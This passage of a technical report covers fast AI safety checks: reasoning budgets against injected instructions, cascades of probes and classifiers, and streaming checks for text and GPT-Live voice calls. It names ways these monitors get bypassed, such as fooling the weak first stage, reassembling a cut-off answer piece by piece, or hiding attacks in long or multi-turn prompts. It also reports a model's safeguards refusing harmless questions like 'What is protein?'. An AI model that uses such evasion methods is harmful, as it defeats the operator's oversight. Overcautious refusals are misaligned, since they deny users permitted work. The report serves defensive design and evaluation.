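Half of the increase in attempts came with the first step up from the lowest reasoning level, so even a little extra reasoning may be worth adding. But each average is based on only 20 successful attacks, and the averages don't rise consistently across the middle levels. Results from a reasoning model's lowest level also don't show what happens with reasoning switched off.

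Later work on open models found a similar split. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off when it reached the budget and added the word "Wait" when it ended early. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in its input, up from 35% with the smallest. It also leaked secrets from its prompt less often. Refusal of plainly harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

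Longer thinking is therefore most useful in products that read web pages, emails or other untrusted material. Every length Wu and colleagues tested is too slow for the voice example, because even 100 tokens take a second to generate at 100 tokens a second. A chat product with a two-second limit could fit about 100 tokens of thinking.

Extra reasoning can also do harm if an attacker can read it, whereas a fast mode has little or no reasoning to expose. When Wu and colleagues examined only the reasoning of one 14-billion-parameter model, the share free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% at the smallest reasoning budget to under 20% at the largest.

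McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that longer reasoning mainly helps models that already have some resistance to an attack. They cite OpenAI's results on doctored images, where maximum reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

They also tried a method that adds less computation, using the prompt to tell the model to disregard the attacker's material. This made attacks much harder on an image-reading model extensively trained to resist them, and repeating the instruction helped further. It did not help an ordinary model. An extra paragraph of instructions adds far less delay than a paragraph of reasoning, which matters for fast deployments. The experiments used manipulated images, so an operator would have to test whether the method also works for text.

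### Reviewing a draft, or choosing among several

In a self-review, the model writes a draft, checks it against the safety rules and rewrites it if necessary. Harmful detail is easier to recognise in a finished draft than to foresee from the request. But the model may repeat its mistake when reviewing the draft. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning rarely changes a model's initial decision, which gives some reason to doubt self-review, although they studied reasoning before an answer and not the review of a finished one.

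The delay is the larger problem. In the voice example, the draft takes 0.8 seconds and a 300-token review adds three seconds, before any rewriting. A 400-token chat answer takes four seconds to draft, and the user can't start reading in the meantime. Self-review suits overnight jobs and background agents, or the few chat requests that an earlier check flagged.

Another method is to have the model write several drafts and let a classifier choose the safest. How much this helps depends on whether the model fails on the same requests each time. Suppose 10% of its answers to a set of hard requests are unsafe. If every draft carries the same independent 10% risk on every request, three drafts will all be unsafe only 0.1% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same tenth of the requests, three drafts are no better than one. An operator who has run each test request several times with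 reasoning off can use those results to tell which case is closer.

The drafts can run in parallel, so the delay is the time for the longest draft plus the selection, but three drafts use about three times the computing power. Like self-review, this method prevents the product from showing the answer as the model writes it. That matters less in code completion, where the editor usually needs the complete suggestion anyway. A small classifier might choose among three suggestions in the 64 ms that Zed has to spare at the median, if running three at once doesn't slow them all down.

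### A second model that reads the policy

A separate model can also judge the request or the answer. Most classifiers learn fixed rules from labelled examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two open-weight models that instead read a policy supplied by the developer, reason about whether the content breaks it, and return a label. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models grew out of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that lets OpenAI update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

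OpenAI tested the models on two sets of moderation examples. The F1 scores below combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
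| gpt-oss-20b, without the safeguard training | 75.9% | 78.7% |

The smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one, so an operator with a tight latency budget has little reason to choose the larger one for this kind of content. *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI's download page for the larger model, recommends the smaller one for lower latency.

Even the smaller model is slow for a voice call. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. Elsewhere, OpenAI says only that the flexibility of reasoning "sometimes" justifies the added delay. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, but even a 30-token review would take 300 ms at 100 tokens a second. In the voice example, that review could run in parallel with the main model if the judge can process the request in the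 remaining 150 ms.

Uberti and Malkani describe a way to save some of the reading time. When a voice session starts, OpenAI loads the conversation's initial context into the slower model before that model is needed. An operator could likewise load the safety policy into a judge in advance, leaving only the latest exchange to read. Writing the review would still take the same amount of time.

A fast deployment can still run a full policy review after the reply has gone out, for example to decide whether to restrict an account. It can also use full reviews to label examples for training a small classifier, or as the slower stage of a cascade, which runs only on requests that a faster classifier flags as suspicious.

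### Whether faster hardware widens the budget

At 3,000 tokens a second, a model could write the 300-token policy review in 100 ms. But operators may not use that speed for safety checks, because they could use it for faster answers, longer answers or lower costs instead.

Recent benchmarks suggest that expectations of speed rise as hardware improves. The Decoder reported that in 2026 MLCommons added an interactive test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a minimum token rate five times higher. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* says the tighter limits reflect real deployments. NVIDIA reports the output of its newer Vera Rubin chips on DeepSeek-R1 under limits of 2 seconds to the first token and 80 ms for each later one. An operator who uses extra capacity to serve more people within the same limits gains no time for checks.

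Zed cut the average output of its code completion model from about 270 tokens to 90, which made the median suggestion 53 ms faster and reduced the number of servers needed by 30%. An operator could have used those 53 ms to run a classifier and kept the old response time. Zed's coding agent, by contrast, got slower. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the time within which 90% of turns finished rose from 294 to 425 seconds over three weeks in March 2026, perhaps because of busier servers or longer tasks.

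An operator who wants to use the time saved by faster hardware for better checks should reserve part of the latency budget for them, such as 100 ms on 99% of requests. Otherwise a product team can use up that time by switching to a larger model or longer answers before anyone considers a better classifier.

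## Chaining cheap and expensive classifiers

A spare 100 ms is enough for a small classifier but not for a careful review, and carefully reviewing every request would be too expensive for most products. A cascade screens all traffic with a check that uses very little compute and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. It needs no chain of thought, so it suits a fast mode. The best-documented example, from Anthropic, refuses about one request in 2,000 and adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of a large model. But it covers a narrow range of subjects, and anything the first check misses gets through.

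### The stages, from the bottom up

The cheapest stage is an activation probe. For each token, every layer of the main model produces a list of several thousand numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe by running labelled examples through the main model and adjusting *w* and *b* until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

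The main model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe that reads all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small language model used as a separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found that probes on a 32-billion-parameter model detected unsafe answers about as well as two text classifiers, with far less extra computation.

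The difficult part is combining the scores of many tokens into one verdict. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a single harmful sentence, while using the highest score can flag a whole conversation because of one odd word. Newer designs often average over short stretches of neighbouring tokens and then use the highest average. When Anthropic trains its probe, it averages over 16 tokens and gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so without this weighting the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless openings of conversations that later turned harmful.

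The middle stage is a small language model trained to label text. It takes more compute than a probe because it has to process the text itself, but it works with any main model. Developers who use the main model through an API can't see its activations, so they have to start with this stage.

The top stage is a large model that reads the whole exchange, including earlier turns and the answer so far. It may also reason about a written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. A cascade doesn't need all three stages. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems that go directly from a probe to a language model.

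### The arithmetic of two stages

Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful. Stage one flags a share *r₁* of the harmful requests and a share *f₁* of the harmless ones. Stage two blocks a share *r₂* of the harmful requests that reach it and a share *f₂* of the harmless ones. If the stages cost *c₁* and *c₂* per request, then:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

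share sent to stage two: e = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

expected cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Stage one catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Stage two catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
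| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by stage one | 950 | 199,980 |
| Blocked by stage two | 855 | about 2,000 |
| Let through | 145 | about 9,997,000 |

The more compute-intensive stage runs on about 2% of traffic, and the cascade wrongly blocks only 0.02% of harmless requests. But harmful requests are so rare that 70% of the blocked requests are harmless. An operator who automatically banned every account with a blocked request would mostly ban innocent people.

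The formulas are exact only if the operator measures stage two's rates on the requests that stage one passes to it. Harmless requests that a probe flags are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic will be too low. The harmful requests that stage one catches may also be more obvious, in which case stage two's recall will be higher on them than on harmful requests in general.

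The cascade saves computation mostly because stage two rarely runs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses almost the same formula for computation but leaves out harmful requests because there are so few. For illustration, it assumes that a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and a large classifier uses 25%. With these figures, the cascade in the example would use 0.1% + 2% × 25%, or 0.6%, compared with 25% for running the large classifier on everything.

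The recall of a third stage multiplies in the same way. If a small text classifier with 95% recall sat between the two stages, the combined recall would fall from 85.5% to 81%. The extra stage would reduce the load on the large model, but the operator would have to make the earlier stages flag more to recover the lost recall.

### Moving the thresholds

Lowering a stage's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The table uses invented rates to show how different settings might change the example.

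| Setting | Stage one flags (harmful / harmless) | Stage two blocks (harmful / harmless) | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Traffic reaching stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% / 2% | 90% / 1% | 855 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Lower threshold at stage one | 99% / 10% | 90% / 1% | 891 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Higher threshold at stage one | 85% / 0.5% | 90% / 1% | 765 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Lower threshold at stage two | 95% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 912 | 6,000 | 2% |

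Here, lowering the threshold at stage two is the better choice. It catches 57 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, with no extra computation. Lowering it at stage one catches only 36 more harmful requests, wrongly blocks 8,000 more harmless ones and makes stage two run five times as often. The comparison is a little unfair to stage one, because stage two would easily clear many of the extra requests passed to it. Real classifiers might reverse the result, so both changes are worth testing.

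Stage two cannot recover the 50 harmful requests that stage one missed, so even a perfect stage two would catch only 950. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may help attackers, who only need to get the weak classifier to rate a harmful request as harmless with high confidence so that it never reaches the stronger one.

Random checks won't reveal many of these misses either. If the operator sent 1% of the unflagged traffic to stage two after the replies had gone out, stage two would review about 98,000 requests, which would include an average of only 0.5 harmful ones. Testing stage one on a collection of known attacks would measure its recall much better.

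A cascade can also have two thresholds at stage one. It clears requests below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to stage two. The combined recall is then:

recall = share above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × r₂

If 60% of harmful requests score above the upper threshold and 35% fall between the two thresholds, recall is 60% + 35% × 90%, or 91.5%. This is higher than 85.5% because stage two can no longer clear the most suspicious requests. If 0.005% of harmless requests also scored above the upper threshold, wrongful blocks would rise from 2,000 to about 2,500.

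Some operators have a fixed budget for the expensive classifier. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes a rule for choosing which requests to send to it, which can guarantee either a limit on the number of calls or a level of safety performance. Attackers may be able to use up a limit by sending thousands of suspicious but harmless requests, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to hold or release a suspicious request once the budget is gone.

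### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's initial system, in which one classifier checks every request and another checks every answer, with no cascade. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model uses to generate harmful and harmless examples. Other programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new subject, the company can rewrite the list and generate new examples.

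The study's main results come from three versions of the system.

| Version | Subjects covered | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Main test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | About 4,720 hours of attacks by people |
| Improved | The same | About 1.74% | A sample of prompts from those attacks |
| Improved, narrower | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Automated jailbreaks, over 95% of them blocked |

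The human testing and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimates that 183 took an active part. The 4,720 hours are also an estimate, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly every question in a subject. No attack in the 113 reports got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. That is good evidence that classifiers can resist determined attackers, but the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

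The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so they amount to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic chose the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

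Anthropic estimates that the narrower version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its classifiers used the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper than the prototype's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and helped keep the cost down.

### Adding a cascade and a probe

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among innocent material, or have the model write its answer in terms that looked harmless without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but took 50% more computation.

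They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which sent roughly 10% of traffic on to the second stage. The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because a newer second-stage model and more efficient software would have cut computation threefold by themselves.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe on the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe watches every exchange. When its score passes the threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

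final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 past attacks, the pair did substantially better than either one alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers.

| System | Computation (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
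| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to stage two, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For 10 million requests, that means 550,000 reviews and 5,000 refusals, so stage two would have refused about 0.9% of the requests it reviewed, close to the 1% in the worked example.

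The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the first-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%, and the two designs in between refused even less. The clearest gain from adding the probe is that the system needs less computation.

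The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thinner than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If the system were no more robust than the first generation, that many attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic had also changed the main model and half of the test questions before testing the final system. Caution is sensible because experts outside the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of text classifiers, although no tester in the programme found one.

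Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. A fast deployment usually runs a smaller model, but the second-stage classifier still needs as much computation. If the main model were itself the size of Haiku 4.5, reviewing 5.5% of exchanges would add roughly 5%, still far less than reviewing everything.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. The probes check the user's side of the conversation, including earlier turns, but not the model's answer.

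The cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the test data, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so this saving implies that roughly 2% of requests go to Flash. For the setting with the fewest errors, the paper gives this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide, so the large saving is more certain than the small gain in accuracy.

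The paper also shows how much the threshold depends on how serious the developer considers each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave each kind a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. They first gave a missed attack a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks.

| Result for the same probe design | Missed attack weighted 1 | Missed attack weighted 5 |
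|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A security company and the developer of a general coding assistant could reasonably choose different columns. False alarms on cybersecurity questions more than tripled, which would constantly bother the security company's customers but hardly affect most other people.

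According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for some high-risk subjects, but its first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a subject such as biology. If it does, a more expensive check follows. Recognising the subject is easier than recognising bad intent, so this first stage should miss less, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second stage.

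### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Safety checks on a fast consumer product also have to cover conversations in which nobody is trying to do harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They generated the training examples with GPT-4o and tested the probes on other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

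At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model in the comparison caught 55%, but a probe needs around a million times less computation than such models. Neither is accurate enough to block anything by itself. In a cascade, the threshold can be much lower because a false alarm only triggers another check. At false positive rates of 20% to 40%, the probes caught substantially more high-stakes conversations.

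Combining the two classifiers usually worked better than using either alone. An 8-billion-parameter classifier reached its full accuracy when it reviewed only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain. McKenzie and colleagues picked these by taking the scores closest to the median. That rule suited their test collections, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, but it would work poorly in real traffic. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so the scores closest to the median belong to ordinary requests, and dangerous ones would score much higher.

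A single word can cause these probes to misclassify an input. One flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". As few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved performance, so a small team could adapt such a probe to its own product.

### Compute overhead is not delay

Anthropic calculated the 23.7% from its token prices, and Kramár and colleagues also report cost, so none of the percentages above measures how long a user waits. A check can use a lot of computation without adding delay if it runs alongside the main model, and a check that uses very little can still hold up the reply while it waits its turn.

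*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) has actual timings, taken on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

| Check | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Separate text classifier with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50 to 90 ms |
| Probe that runs its own model | 16 to 26 ms |
| Probe that shares the main model's computation | about 4 ms |

All of these would fit into the 100 ms left over in the voice example. A probe followed by the slowest text classifier would take about 94 ms, leaving only about 6 ms for queueing. Data-centre hardware may be faster, but long prompts and heavy traffic could easily cancel out that gain, so an operator has to repeat the measurement under realistic load.

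In a cascade, only the few replies that depend on stage two wait longer. These waits probably cluster in a small number of calls, so most callers would never notice them, but people who discuss sensitive subjects often would. Attacks also arrive in bursts, and if a burst raises the share of replies sent to stage two from 2% to 10%, the operator needs five times the stage-two capacity or the queue will use up the latency budget.

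### What these cascades leave uncovered

The main limit of these classifiers, as of OpenAI's misuse classifiers, is that they cover only certain subjects. Anthropic's classifiers in these studies detect help with weapons, and the Gemini probes detect help with cyberattacks. An operator could write a constitution for other subjects, such as self-harm or medical advice, and train more classifiers, but the wrongful refusals would add up. Ten classifiers that each refuse a different 0.05% of harmless requests would together refuse 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues' two improved versions show the same effect. The version covering four kinds of weapon had 1.74% refusals, while the version covering one kind added 0.38 percentage points.

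A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in the subjects that the classifiers cover. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated checks on every request, aimed mainly at cyberattacks and biology. In its billing guide for the model, Anthropic says it tuned the checks "first for robustness", so they sometimes stop harmless technical work. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered them at launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though it kept a wide safety margin for cyberattacks. A company that makes software for biologists should measure refusals on its own traffic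 and ignore the average across all users.

Long inputs are another weak point. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks, and a standard design that gives more weight to important tokens missed 88%. A redesigned probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch, missed 3%. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. If a coding assistant puts a whole codebase into the prompt, its probe therefore needs testing on attacks hidden in long prompts before anyone relies on it.

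Attacks that build up over several turns remain harder to detect. The redesigned probe missed 26% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. Text classifiers may also work better on prompts unlike their training data. In *D²-Monitor* (2026), a study of language models that refine many tokens at once, a small text classifier trained on one collection of prompts scored 80.4% on another, while the probes scored 72% to 75%.

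A probe is also tied to one version of one model, because its weights refer to that model's internal numbers. A new model needs a new probe, and even a modest update can make an old one less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested old probes after further safety training of a 3-billion-parameter model. The probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Quantization, a common way to speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely, caused no comparable loss. A probe designed to survive updates helped on this model but made results worse on a larger one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also treats such probes as tied to a specific saved version of a model.

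Operators should retest a probe after every training update. Switching reasoning off matters less for a probe that reads only the request, since the model processes the request before any reasoning starts. A probe that reads the answer may behave differently in a fast mode, so its developers should train it on answers produced in that mode.

Determined attackers can defeat all of these systems some of the time. Google's probes and the language models they were compared with all missed at least some publicly known jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Anthropic makes repeated attempts more expensive by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It charges only in the categories where the classifiers least often block harmless requests, such as biology.

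## Checking text and speech while they are being produced

A classifier that checks the answer always lags a little behind the model, so the operator has to decide how much the user may see or hear before the check finishes. The operator can hold the answer until then, show or play it immediately and cut it off if the classifier flags it, or let it through and review it afterwards.

### Hold, cut off or review

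*Predict, Don't React* (2026), which introduces a classifier for unfinished answers, describes an undesirable choice between holding text back, which adds delay, and showing it early, which creates an "exposure window" in which the user may already have read something unsafe. An operator can calculate the length of this window.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and a classifier checks the answer every 50 tokens, taking 0.3 seconds per check. In the worst case, a harmful passage begins just after a check starts. The model writes 50 tokens of it before the next check starts and another 30 while that check runs. By the time the system stops the answer, the user has seen 80 tokens of the passage, or about 60 English words.

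longest exposure = tokens between checks + (tokens per second × seconds per check)

Keeping the display 80 tokens behind the model prevents this exposure. The answer then starts 0.8 seconds later but appears at the normal speed. For a 400-token answer, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Extra wait before the answer starts | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 4.3 seconds | None |
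| Hold back 80 tokens | 0.8 seconds | None |
| Show at once and cut off | None | Up to 80 tokens |
| Review afterwards | None | Up to 400 tokens |

These figures are for a classifier that recognises a harmful passage from its first token. If the classifier needs 20 tokens of evidence, the worst case rises from 80 tokens to 99, and the operator has to hold back 19 more tokens.

Checking more often helps only up to a point. With a check every 10 tokens, the longest exposure is still 40 tokens, because the model writes 30 of them while the check runs. The system also needs five times as many checks, with about three running at any moment. Checking every 10 tokens with a classifier that takes 30 ms would reduce the longest exposure to 13 tokens.

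Whether 80 tokens is too many depends on the harm. A chat product can probably tolerate showing half an insult and then apologizing. But a wrong medicine dose fits into ten tokens, and deleting it from the screen doesn't help once someone has read it. Software that calls a model through an API can also save every token as it arrives. An attacker could try to collect a 400-token answer containing forbidden instructions in five 80-token pieces, asking each time for the part after the cut. Cutting answers off is therefore weak protection against dangerous instructions unless the provider also acts against accounts that repeatedly trigger the cutoff.

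A review done after an answer is delivered is too late to stop that answer, but it can cover the whole conversation. This makes it suitable for detecting harms that develop over many exchanges and for making decisions about accounts.

Operators can also combine the arrangements by showing text immediately and pausing when a lightweight check flags something. OpenAI's misuse classifiers for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer in this way. An activation probe that averages its scores over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's does in training, takes almost no time to run, so about 16 tokens of a harmful passage might appear before the probe flags it. If a slower classifier then needs 0.3 seconds to confirm the flag, pausing keeps the exposure at about 16 tokens. Without a pause, another 30 tokens would appear in that time, bringing the total to about 46.

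### Judging an unfinished answer

A safety warning and a dangerous instruction can both begin with "Mixing bleach with ammonia", so a classifier that has to decide after those four words can't tell them apart. The difference is easy to see in the finished answer.

*FreoStream* (2026) describes the usual design for checking text as it appears. After each new token, a classifier labels the text safe or unsafe, based on the user's request and everything the model has written so far. A single "unsafe" label stops the answer. According to *FreoStream*, the lack of later context makes these classifiers block too many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and makes them less reliable against jailbreaks.

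Stopping an answer after a single flag makes false alarms more common. Suppose each judgement has an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text. A 400-token answer judged at every token then has a 3.9% chance of being wrongly stopped, compared with 0.01% if the whole answer is judged once. Judgements on neighbouring tokens tend to agree, so the true figure would be lower, but a tiny error rate per token can still become an intolerable one per answer. Requiring two flags in a row would remove many false alarms, but harmful text would continue for longer before being stopped.

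*SentGuard* (2026) checks complete sentences instead. Its classifier runs while the model continues writing, and the product releases only the sentences that have passed. *SentGuard* argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, especially in long reasoning, where evidence of harm builds up gradually. If sentences average 25 tokens, a 400-token answer needs 16 checks. With the same 0.3-second classifier, the first sentence would appear after about 0.55 seconds, so this method would suit text chat better than a voice product that can add only 100 ms of delay. The system also needs a limit on how much text it holds for each check, since a block of code may run for hundreds of tokens without a full stop.

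StreamGuard, the classifier in *Predict, Don't React*, instead forecasts harm from the text so far. Suppose a model could finish a half-written answer in ten equally likely ways, seven of them harmful. A classifier that looks for the point where the text turns unsafe would find nothing yet, whereas a good forecast would put the risk at 70%. If that forecast came 80 tokens before the harmful passage began, stopping the answer then would prevent the exposure in the earlier example. However, stopping every answer with a 70% forecast would also stop some that would have ended harmlessly. Training is also easier because nobody has to mark the exact token at which each example becomes unsafe.

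The accuracy a vendor reports for finished answers can overstate how well a classifier works on partial ones. *SentGuard* tests its classifier on both, using five datasets, including XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. An operator can make the same comparison with past answers whose verdicts are known, by running the classifier on each full answer and then on the text up to each point where a live check would occur.

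That comparison should account for when a classifier flags an answer as well as the final label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 180 of 200 harmful answers when it reads them whole. When it reads them in growing pieces, it flags 170, but 50 of those flags come after the dangerous detail has appeared. Its recall is 90% on whole answers and 85% on partial ones, but it prevents the harm in only 60% of cases, which is the relevant figure for a product that shows text immediately.

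### Why speech changes the timing

A voice system that writes its reply as text and then reads it aloud can start speaking promptly and still check nearly all of the reply before the caller hears it. An 80-token reply takes 0.8 seconds to write at 100 tokens a second but about 24 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute. If a classifier takes another 0.3 seconds to check the whole reply, the caller has heard only two or three words by the time it finishes.

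The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how OpenAI moved away from that design. OpenAI's second system, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model but still waited for the user to stop talking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool.

This makes conversation more natural but probably leaves less time for each check, because a model that has to react when the caller interrupts can't prepare its speech very far ahead. If a system checked every two seconds of speech and each check took 0.3 seconds, a caller could hear 2.3 seconds of a harmful reply, or about six words. OpenAI didn't give the real figures for GPT-Live in its launch announcement or safety report.

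### What happens during a GPT-Live call

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two models: GPT-Live-1, for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, for free users. OpenAI checks what the caller says and what the model generates as the conversation unfolds. When it detects possibly unsafe content, the system can:

- steer the model towards a safer reply or interrupt it
- play a spoken safety message
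- show sources of support as text, such as a crisis helpline
- end the call in higher-risk cases.

This range of responses is useful because live checks make mistakes. A caller might hardly notice if the conversation is steered unnecessarily but would notice a dropped call, so the threshold for steering can be much lower than the threshold for hanging up. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. If 100 million of them each made one harmless call a week, wrongly ending 0.1% of those calls would cut off 100,000 people each week.

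Some protections apply to particular risks. For biological and chemical weapons, automated monitors can interrupt and end a call, and OpenAI can make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it. For hacking, OpenAI relies partly on GPT-Live being unable to run code and having little access to tools of its own. Parents can decide whether a linked teenager may use voice, and OpenAI may notify them when there are signs of possible self-harm.

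OpenAI also applies its usual monitoring and enforcement after the fact, which lets it measure how common a problem is and act against accounts. Since the end of July, it has added an inaudible watermark to supported GPT-Live audio so people can later check where a recording came from. The watermark could help in investigating a scam call, but it wouldn't protect the person who answered.

When GPT-Live hands a harder question to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch), the two models share the conversation's context but run separately, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. OpenAI says the delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. GPT-Live still speaks the reply to the caller and may shorten or rephrase the result, so a product needs to check the spoken reply as well as the delegated answer.

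### How GPT-Live scored against Advanced Voice Mode

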